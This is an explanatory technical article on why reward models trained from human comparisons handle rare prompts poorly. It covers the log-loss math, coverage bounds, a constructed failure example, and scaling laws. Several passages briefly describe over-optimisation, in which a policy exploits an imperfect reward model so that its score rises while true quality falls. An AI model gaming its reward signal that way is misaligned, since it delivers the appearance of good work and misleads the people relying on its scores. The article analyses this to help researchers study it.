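# Reward models and rare behaviours: why scale helps slowly in the long tail, and what targeted human feedback adds

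## What a reward model learns, and what counts as rare

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a candidate answer and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of language models (networks that generate text) use reward models to turn human judgements into a training signal. People can label only a small sample of what users will ask, mostly common kinds of request. It is therefore unclear how accurate the scores are for uncommon requests, and whether a larger network or better-chosen human labels would improve them more cheaply.

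Reward models are part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on a reward that a designer writes by hand, and hand-written rewards often fail to capture what the designer wants. For example, an agent may quit a game early to avoid a penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of inferring the goal from people's preferences instead to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to text.

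### From comparisons to a trained policy

People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model, called the policy, then trains against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. In the paper's first step, before the comparisons, the model learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. People wrote most of those answers.

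About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the contractor preferred.

To fit the reward model, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write out in full:

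$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

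Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the log-loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds 0.05 to the sum behind the average if the model scores the preferred answer three points higher than the other, and 3.05 if three points lower. Every comparison has the same weight, however rare its kind of prompt, so a kind of prompt influences the fit through how many comparisons it has and how badly the model gets them wrong.

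The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, they split labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. On about a quarter of the training items, the models gave a higher average score to the answer the labeler had rejected. The researchers think many of those labels are wrong. A reward model's low accuracy on some group of prompts may therefore partly reflect disagreement among people.

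In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Too much pressure on an imperfect score produces over-optimisation, in which the score still rises while true quality falls.

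According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the premise of learning a separate reward model is that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, so the reward model's errors on new cases should shrink faster with each added label than the policy's would. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the separation also lets developers test the reward model on its own before any policy trains against it.

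### Four things called "the tail"

Statisticians call the common part of a distribution its head and the uncommon part its tail. In writing on language models, "tail" refers to at least four different things, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

In the simplest sense, what is rare is a type of prompt that seldom appears in the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort their comparison prompts by use, and 45.6% asked for open-ended generation while 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text. More than 96% of the data was in English. How much of a dataset counts as rare depends on how narrow the categories are, so a figure such as "1% of prompts" means little unless the categories are specified. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a study of a public website where users vote between two models' answers, sorted the prompts into 600 clusters. The largest held 1% of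 the prompts and the rest dropped quickly below 0.5%, so nearly every cluster was rare. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) grouped prompts from the LMArena dataset into much broader categories and found that programming and software made up about 30%. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), ten of 29 topics accounted for over 78% of the prompts that fitted any topic, while about 24,000 prompts fitted none. Experiments on coverage, on mixtures of common and rare training tasks, and on which comparisons to label mostly concern rare prompts.

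*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measures how rare a fact is by counting documents in the text on which a language model first trains. For the question of where Dante was born, it counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A common kind of request can still call for a very rare fact, because people often ask for birthplaces and most people are obscure. The evidence on factual recall concerns this kind of rarity and involves no human comparisons.

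"Rare" can also describe an answer that a model seldom produces, even to an ordinary prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They found many prompts for which that chance was small but not zero, including prompts that the model nearly always refused. If a behaviour appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten, but a service that gives a million answers will produce it about a hundred times. This sense of rarity matters for deliberate searches for failures. It also matters for policy training, which can make an answer frequent even if the original model hardly ever gave it and no labeler ever saw it.

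The high-reward tail is the few exceptionally good answers to a given prompt. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a reward model's ability to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. People have few excellent answers to compare when a model rarely writes them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) looks at the top end of the reward model's own scores by sampling many answers to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. It reports a pattern in which correct answers score better on average, but incorrect ones may still dominate among the very highest scores. In this tail, an answer is rare only relative to other answers to the same prompt, and the prompt itself may be common. These results matter when a policy trains against the score.

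Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish context coverage, the share of all possible prompts for which people gave feedback, from output coverage, the share of possible answers to those prompts that people judged. Both are tiny in practice. Rare prompts are a problem of context coverage, while rarely produced answers and exceptionally good ones are problems of output coverage. Collecting more kinds of prompt does not directly help with either kind of answer.

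### How an average hides rare prompts

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons that it did not train on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the standard definition: the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. That is a plain average, so common prompts dominate it. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, writes the inputs as a mixture, a fraction $\alpha$ from the head and $1 - \alpha$ from the tail. Overall accuracy then splits the same way:

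$$A = \alpha\,A_{\text{head}} + (1 - \alpha)\,A_{\text{tail}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a reward model judges 99% of prompts with 90% accuracy and the remaining 1% with 55%, little better than chance. Its average accuracy is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 55 = 89.65%. Raising accuracy on the rare prompts from 55% to 85% increases the average to 89.95%, a gain of 0.3 points. If the same effort had instead raised accuracy on the common prompts by one point, the average would have risen by 0.99 points. A team that picks models by average accuracy will therefore choose the one-point improvement on common prompts over the 30-point improvement on rare ones.

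The repair is also hard to detect. A test set of 1,000 comparisons drawn from the same mixture contains about ten rare ones. Chance alone moves the overall score by about one point either way, three times the effect of the repair. It moves accuracy on the ten rare comparisons by around 16 points, so an evaluator who scored them separately could still be unsure whether anything had changed. Detecting the change requires a test set that deliberately includes a much larger share of rare prompts than users send.

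Reporting separate scores helps up to a point. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test for reward models, divides its prompts into six domains, but each domain has its own common and rare cases. Separate scores can also reveal weaknesses that have little to do with rarity. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered test inputs and measured how much reward models' judgements worsened. The judgements held up well in mathematics and code but poorly in chat and safety. Chat is a common use of language models, and the paper's explanation is that good answers there are more subjective and depend more on context.

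### The claim, taken apart

The claim that targeted human feedback repairs rare cases better than scale does runs together three propositions:

1. Scale (more parameters, data and computation) improves performance on rare inputs more slowly than it improves the average.
2. Reward models share this weakness.
3. Human feedback aimed at rare cases is a cheaper repair than scale.

Whether scale helps slowly on rare prompts is a separate question from whether targeted labels are a better use of money. A bigger model might improve quickly on rare prompts and still cost far more than a few hundred well-chosen labels. Scale might also help slowly while targeted labels do no better.

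One way to test whether scale helps slowly on rare inputs is to train models of several sizes on the same data and score common and rare inputs separately. Separate scores are needed because average loss, which falls roughly as a power law in model size, does not show which inputs improved. Slow gains would show up as rare scores that lag behind common ones, or that become useful only at impractically large model sizes. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of their day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts. Evidence against slow gains would be that larger models improve mainly on rare inputs. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in experiments where only the larger models learned tasks that were both infrequent and complex. The stronger claim that scale never helps with rare inputs already looks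 wrong, but it is still unclear how quickly scale helps and how much that costs.

Direct evidence about reward models would come from running the same experiment on them, with several sizes trained on one set of comparisons and accuracy broken down by how common the prompt is. Liu asserts that reward models fail systematically on rare inputs and treats the exploitation of their scores as a consequence, but this is a position paper without experiments. Findings about ordinary language models are some evidence, since a reward model usually starts out as one, but they aren't conclusive because the reward model then learns from a far smaller and differently skewed set of human labels.

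InstructGPT shows that rarity in the training data is, by itself, a poor guide to how well a model will handle a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues saw it follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. But when they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered possible reasons. They suspected that too few training prompts had contained a false premise. These observations come from informal trials of the policy on prompts that the researchers picked by hand.

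The claim about cost needs the strictest comparison. Targeted labels should improve performance on rare inputs more than the same number of randomly chosen labels, without harming performance on common inputs. They should also cost less in total, including the work of finding the rare cases, than a larger model with the same gain. It would count against the claim if targeted labels only matched random ones, or if the improvement didn't extend beyond the labelled prompts.

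Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, and tuning even the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took about a sixtieth of the computation spent on training GPT-3. This early result shows that human feedback can improve answers on average with much less computation than scaling takes. It doesn't show the same for rare behaviours, because Ouyang and colleagues compared the models on customers' prompts taken together, and most of the feedback was on prompts as customers happened to send them. They expected that asking people to hunt for failures would sharply reduce how often the model wrongly accepts a false premise, but they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard practice of repeatedly collecting fresh human feedback as costly and slow.

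## How fitting to the average comparison leaves rare cases undetermined

The log-loss is an average over comparisons, so it is also a weighted average over kinds of prompt. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of the comparisons comes from prompts of kind $k$, and let $L_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on that kind alone. Then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\,L_k(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\,\nabla L_k(\theta)$$

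The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so each kind of prompt contributes to every step in proportion to its share of the data.

How hard a kind of prompt pulls on the parameters also depends on how badly the model still gets it wrong. For one comparison with loss $\ell$, the step is proportional to

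$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, d, \qquad d = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

where $d$ is the lead of the preferred answer over the other one. The factor $1 - \sigma(d)$ is the remaining error: the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler didn't make. It is 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by three points and 0.95 if it trails by three.

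Suppose a rare kind of prompt makes up 1% of the data, and the error is 0.95 on those prompts and 0.05 on everything else. Multiplying share by error gives 0.0095 for the rare prompts and 0.0495 for the rest, so the common prompts have about five times as much influence on training. Later, when the error on common prompts has fallen to 0.005, their product is 0.00495, and the rare prompts have almost twice as much influence. In this example, a small share mostly delays learning. The error on rare prompts persists if training stops early or if the data contain too few rare comparisons to learn from. It can also persist if common and rare prompts require opposing changes to the model.

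The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\, d$, measures how sensitive the lead is to the parameters, and it varies a lot between comparisons. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, relate it to the hidden representation $h$, the list of numbers that the network computes from a prompt and an answer just before its last layer turns them into a score. They show that the size of the update is at most a constant times the error times the distance between the two answers' representations. If one answer copies the other except for one logical mistake, the representations are nearly identical and the update is weak, even when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

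On the original RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and the weakest updates in the reasoning category. They then rescaled each update to cancel the effect of distance. With the same 80,000 comparisons, accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for a reward model with two billion parameters and from 71.7% to 76.9% for one with three billion, while the averages over all categories rose by less than two points. The categories aren't sorted by how common they are, so this is only indirect evidence about rare prompts. But it shows that the number of comparisons can overstate or understate their influence. If a rare kind of prompt has good and bad answers that look alike, it has few comparisons and each one produces a weak update. Rescaling can reduce the second problem without new labels.

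### When the mixture changes the answer

When a reward model cannot tell common prompts from rare ones, it has to make the same prediction for both. For example, a reward model might see only which of two answers is longer. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 70% of the time on 99% of prompts, but only 10% of the time on the other 1%. The model has to give one probability for all prompts, and the log-loss is lowest at the overall frequency, 0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 10% = 69.4%. This is 0.6 percentage points too low for the common prompts and 59.4 points too high for the rare ones, and the two errors cancel when weighted by each group's share of prompts. The model is therefore almost exactly right on the common prompts, but on the rare ones it favours the longer answer when people usually prefer the shorter one.

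A second input that marks the rare kind of prompt would remove the conflict, because the model could then fit both frequencies. Extra parameters may help similarly if they let a network represent a distinction it previously did not. They may also reduce interference, in which updates from common examples undo what a network learned from rare ones.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a general version of this dependence for answers instead of prompts. When no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution from which developers sampled the answers, even if the preferences stay the same. This happens, for example, when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, since no three scores can match all three preferences.

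The weights matter much less when one setting of the parameters reproduces every choice probability. That setting minimises each $L_k$ separately, so it minimises the weighted sum whatever the weights are. With unlimited data and training, a sufficiently flexible reward model could score a kind of prompt equally well whether that kind made up 1% or 50% of the data. With a finite dataset, the model's scores on rare prompts depend on how much it can carry over from common prompts and how many rare comparisons the dataset contains.

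### When common prompts inform rare ones

A reward model doesn't have to learn every kind of prompt from scratch. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* derives how one training comparison changes the score of an answer to a prompt that isn't in the data. The derivation assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training adjusts only the last layer. Subtracting the result for one unseen answer from the result for another gives the change in the lead between them:

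$$\Delta \bar d = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\;\bar z \cdot z$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $z = h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$ is the difference between the representations of the two training answers, and $\bar z$ is the same difference for the better and worse answers to the unseen rare prompt. If the two differences point in similar directions, $\bar z \cdot z$ is positive and training on the common comparison improves the ranking on the rare prompt. Training has no effect on that ranking if the differences are at right angles, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions.

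Comparisons on ordinary history questions may teach a reward model to penalise invented facts. This should carry over to a question about an obscure village if the model represents invented facts in the same way for both. Ordinary comparisons are less helpful for prompts with a false premise. The better answer in an ordinary comparison usually gives the reasons the user asked for, but the better answer to InstructGPT's question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating says there are none. More ordinary comparisons might therefore strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

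Experiments in the same paper show both successful transfer and its limits. The researchers trained small reward models to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then reworded the answers. Ordinary reward models, which compute the score from the hidden representation, ranked all the reworded answers correctly. Implicit reward models, which use a language model's own probability of writing an answer as its score, got only about 2% right. In a larger test on general chat data, ordinary reward models again handled paraphrases and French and Spanish translations better, although they lost some accuracy. They had no such advantage on mathematics and code. Rewording an answer preserves the meaning that the representation encodes, but a new subject may require a distinction that the training comparisons never covered.

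A recent test of unusual requirements also found weak transfer. Zhou and Li (2026) argue in *RMGAP* that most tests assume one universal idea of a good answer. For sets of candidate answers, they wrote prompts that each suited exactly one candidate, so a generally well-liked answer could be wrong. The best of 24 reward models picked the right candidate 49.27% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with ordinary pairwise accuracy, because choosing from several candidates is harder than choosing between two. Zhou and Li also didn't sort their prompts by frequency, and some of the requirements may be quite common. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a reward model trained on typical comparisons will adapt to whatever a prompt asks for.

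### How many rare comparisons a random sample contains

Where common prompts don't help, the reward model needs comparisons from the rare kind itself. Consider a behaviour that matters on one prompt in 50,000. A random sample of 100,000 comparisons, each on its own prompt, contains two relevant ones on average. The chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

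and the chance that it contains at most one is about 41%. A random sample of 33,000 prompts, as many as InstructGPT's reward model used, would miss the behaviour altogether about half the time.

If the comparisons come from rankings of four answers, each ranking yields six comparisons, so 100,000 comparisons need only about 16,700 prompts. The expected number of relevant comparisons is still two, but because they come in groups of six, the chance of having none rises to about 72%.

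Two labels are also weak evidence when labelers disagree. If each label has a 75% chance of matching what most people would prefer, the chance that both do is only 56%. Twenty labels give a correct majority about 98.6% of the time, and with 200 a wrong majority is practically impossible. A random sample would need a million comparisons to contain 20 relevant ones on average, and 10 million to contain 200. For this one behaviour, 200 chosen comparisons are therefore equivalent to 10 million random ones.

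The 50,000-to-one ratio is the strongest argument for targeted human feedback, but it leaves out several things. The 10 million random comparisons would also teach the model about thousands of other behaviours, while the 200 chosen ones might teach it about only one. Someone also has to find the relevant prompts first, which may take a lot of work if nobody knows the behaviour exists. Finally, the calculation assumes that common prompts teach the model nothing about the rare behaviour. If the rare behaviour shares features with common ones, the reward model may rank it correctly without any relevant comparisons.

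### A reward model that is wrong on one prompt in 100,000

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which random sampling almost always gives the wrong ranking on a rare prompt, even though the correct reward model is available. There are $N$ prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A developer picks $T$ prompts at random, asks people to compare the two answers to each, and fits a reward model by minimising the log-loss. The reward has only two parameters, $\theta$, and the better answer leads by $z \cdot \theta$, where $z$ is the better answer's features minus the worse answer's.

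On all prompts but one, the feature difference is the same. On the one unusual prompt it points elsewhere:

$$z_{\text{common}} = (1,\; 0), \qquad z_{\text{unusual}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The true parameters $\theta^*$ have length $\alpha$, which Das and colleagues set to $2\ln(N - 1)$. The fit may use any parameters up to that length, which includes the true ones. With $N$ = 100,000 prompts, $\alpha$ is 23.03 and $\theta^*$ is (11.51, 19.94). The better answer then scores 11.51 points higher than the other on every prompt, including the unusual one, so a labeler picks it with probability 99.999%.

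Suppose the developer collects $T$ = 1,000 comparisons and none of them falls on the unusual prompt. All 1,000 have the feature difference (1, 0), so the loss depends only on the first parameter. If the labelers picked the better answer every time, a larger first parameter always lowers the loss, so the fit puts the entire permitted length into that parameter and gives (23.03, 0). The better answer leads by 23.03 points on common prompts but trails by 11.51 on the unusual prompt, where the reward model predicts that people will choose the worse answer as often as they actually choose the better one.

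This outcome requires that every random draw misses the unusual prompt and that every labeler chooses the better answer. Each of these has a probability of $(1 - 1/N)^T$, or about 0.99, so both happen with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{2T} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2T}{N} = 0.98$$

The reward model therefore fails on the unusual prompt at least 98% of the time.

The true reward is among the options and fits the 1,000 comparisons almost perfectly, so the error isn't caused by a shortage of parameters. The true reward's average loss on these comparisons is about 0.00001, but the wrong fit's is even lower, about 0.0000000001. Because of this negligible difference in loss on common prompts, fitting selects a reward that gives the wrong ranking on the rare prompt. The same error would occur without the limit on the parameters' length. Ordinary gradient training that starts from (0, 0) would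 never change the second parameter, because no comparison depends on it, and the ranking on the rare prompt would again be backwards.

The transfer from common comparisons to the unusual prompt, $z_{\text{unusual}} \cdot z_{\text{common}}$, is −1/2. So every common comparison pushes the ranking on the unusual prompt the wrong way, half as strongly as it pushes the ranking on common prompts the right way. Adding more common comparisons only makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking on the unusual prompt.

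Das and colleagues don't calculate what a single label on the unusual prompt would do, but it follows from their setup. Suppose the developer adds one comparison there, and the labeler picks the better answer. The best fit still has length $\alpha$, because longer parameters reduce the loss on both kinds of prompt. What remains is its angle $\varphi$ from the first axis, which minimises

$$1000\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{-\alpha\cos\varphi}\big) + \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\alpha\cos(120^\circ - \varphi)}\big)$$

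The minimum is at about 50.3°, while the true angle is 60°. The ranking on the unusual prompt is correct at any angle above 30°.

| | True reward | Fit to 1,000 common comparisons | Fit after one more, on the unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (11.51, 19.94) | (23.03, 0) | (14.7, 17.7) |
| Angle | 60° | 0° | 50.3° |
| Better answer's lead, common prompts | 11.51 | 23.03 | 14.7 |
| Better answer's lead, unusual prompt | 11.51 | −11.51 | 8.0 |

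One new comparison can outweigh 1,000 others because the pull of each kind of comparison on the fit is its share of the data times the model's error on it. The model already predicts the common choices almost perfectly, so their combined pull is small, while its error on the new comparison is nearly one. A mistaken label can therefore do a lot of damage. If the labeler had picked the worse answer, the fit would have turned about 15° the other way and the worse answer's lead would have grown from 11.5 to about 16 points. Labelers in this example make a mistake once in 100,000 comparisons, but InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time, so a real project would need many labels for each rare case.

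The example is highly artificial. Real prompts differ in thousands of features, and common prompts don't all have the same feature difference. If some of them varied along the second direction, they would help determine the second parameter, and the reward model might rank responses to the unusual prompt correctly without a label for it. The example also fixes the features in advance. A better underlying language model might represent the unusual prompt similarly to common ones, so the example doesn't rule out that scale helps. It shows only that having enough parameters to express the right answer doesn't guarantee that the reward model will learn it.

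The size of the failure also depends on how it is measured. Das and colleagues judge a reward model by the prompt on which it does worst, and by that measure the failure is large however rare the prompt is. Averaged over all prompts, the loss of reward is 11.51 divided by 100,000, which is negligible, and accuracy is 99.999%. Whether random sampling has failed depends on how much harm an error on the unusual prompt would do. Das and colleagues use the example to argue for letting an algorithm choose the comparisons, and they propose one.

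### Coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe more generally which parts of a reward model a set of comparisons can determine. They again assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. From the feature differences $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the $n$ comparisons they form the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

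which records how much the data vary in each direction. Statisticians call fitting by the log-loss maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{m + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $C$ depends on how large the features and parameters can be. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted lead on the training comparisons. It shrinks as data accumulate. But it ignores errors in any direction in which the comparisons don't vary. In the example with the unusual prompt, the second parameter is wrong by 19.94, and that error contributes nothing to the left-hand side.

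The same bound reproduces the counting argument. Suppose only one kind of prompt, a rare one with share $q$, provides information about some direction, and its feature differences in that direction have length one. The error in that direction is then at most about $C\sqrt{m/(qn)}$, leaving out the term in $\delta$. Here $qn$ is the number of comparisons from the rare kind. To halve this limit on the error, a developer needs four times as many of them, which under random collection means collecting four times as many comparisons of every kind.

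A policy that trains against the reward model needs more than accurate scores on the training comparisons. Coverage, in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, means that the data vary in the directions that matter for the best answers. To measure it they use the quantity

$$\Lambda = \Big\|\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(x, \pi^*(x))\big] - v\big)\Big\|$$

where $\pi^*(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$ and $v$ is a reference vector that the analyst may choose. The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ magnifies directions in which the comparisons vary little. $\Lambda$ is small when people compared answers that differ in the relevant ways, and it grows without limit when the best answers depend on a direction that hardly appears in the data.

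Plain maximum likelihood can fail even with good coverage. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. This requires some answers to remain almost uncompared even as the total grows. An answer that appears in one comparison and wins by luck can get an extremely high score, and the policy will then select it. On the same problem, a pessimistic method, which lowers scores where data are scarce, has a loss that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$. Too few comparisons can therefore leave scores undetermined, and the policy then tends to select the answers whose scores are too high.

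Rare prompts can still be badly covered when $\Lambda$ is small, because $\Lambda$ averages the best answers over all prompts. A prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 of them hardly affects the average. The guarantee that follows from $\Lambda$ also concerns average reward, so a developer who cares about a particular rare prompt would have to measure its coverage separately.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show how much predicting typical choices differs from learning the reward itself. If people never make mistakes, a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for a learner to predict all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new comparisons from the same source, but the fraction it gets wrong can include every rare case.

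It can be impossible to recover the reward from the same data. If people value accuracy and brevity, and one answer in every comparison is both more accurate and shorter, they will always choose that answer, whatever weight they give each quality. However many of these comparisons are collected, they can't determine how people would choose between an accurate long answer and a less accurate short one. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can recover the weights in cases like this.

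Some noise in people's choices would help determine the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse answer less often when the gap in reward is larger, so the frequency of these mistakes carries information about the weights. This works only if people's mistakes follow the model.

The difficulty disappears in this setting if the learner can choose the comparisons. Each well-chosen comparison roughly halves the range of possible weights, and the number needed for $m$ features and precision $\varepsilon$ grows as $m\log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$. When labels are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat each comparison and take the majority label. However, their method requires a pair of options with exactly the desired feature difference. For a language model, that means writing two answers that differ in one specified way in the network's representation, which may not be feasible.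 The proof supports targeting human feedback in principle, but it doesn't show how many comparisons this would save in practice.

### A hypothesis about circuits for rare cases

These results take the network's features as given and attribute the problem to the data. Liu proposes a cause inside the reward model. The hypothesis is that reward models develop "longtail" circuits, which are separate groups of neurons that work together and are active mainly on rare inputs. Because rare inputs provide little training signal, these circuits would be inaccurate and overconfident, and a policy could exploit them.

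The paper calls a circuit specialised for the tail if its average activity on rare inputs exceeds its average activity on common ones by more than a set threshold. It then states a limit on the loss for rare inputs:

$$L_{\text{tail}} \;\le\; L_{\text{head}} + C\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}|\,\log(1/\delta)}{N_{\text{tail}}}} + \beta\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}, \mathcal{C}_{\text{head}})$$

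$|\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}|$ is the number of circuits specialised for rare inputs, $N_{\text{tail}}$ is the number of rare training examples, and $\mathrm{Div}$ stands for how much the two groups of circuits differ. Liu doesn't prove this inequality or define $\mathrm{Div}$ precisely. The middle term shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples. The bound by Zhu and colleagues does the same without referring to circuits, so finding that pattern wouldn't confirm the hypothesis. The last term is more distinctive because it would allow a gap between common and rare inputs even with unlimited rare data.

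The support comes by analogy from Liu's earlier work on how language models process rare words. The paper has no experiments and concedes that circuits in real networks may overlap instead of specialising cleanly. It outlines a test in which researchers would find neurons that are more active on rare comparisons, alter their activity, and measure how the scores change. A drop in accuracy only on rare comparisons would be evidence for specialised circuits, while a drop on both rare and common ones would suggest that they share the same machinery.

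## What extra parameters buy on rare tasks

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the average loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), better known as the Chinchilla paper, fitted the formula that much later work uses:

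$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because language is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants. The middle term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in $N$ shrinks it by the same factor.

Estimates of $\alpha$ vary from 0.076, measured in the 2020 work, to 0.46, quoted by Huang and colleagues. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use 0.35 for the Chinchilla models. A tenfold increase in parameters would remove 16% of the middle term at the lowest estimate and 65% at the highest. Part of the disagreement may come from the fitting, because the 2020 formula has no constant $E$. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling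 laws*, warn that leaving it out can easily give an exponent less than half the correct value.

The formula describes only the average. To explain which predictions improve as a model grows, researchers need a theory of what it learns and in what order.

### A power law from a ranked list of skills

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived a power law from about the simplest learner possible, a lookup table. Every item belongs to some type $k$, which comes up with probability $p_k$ and determines the right answer. The table gives the right answer if that type has come up before and fails otherwise. After $n$ examples, its expected error is

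$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,(1 - p_k)^n$$

because an error requires that type $k$ was absent from all $n$ examples and then comes up. Most of the error comes from types with a frequency of around $1/n$. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is a power of its rank. If $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes a hundred times as much data to cut the error tenfold.

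Hutter's theory covers only the amount of data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to the size of the network. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers, and that the network either has a skill or lacks it. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, networks learn skills in order of frequency, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law:

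$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

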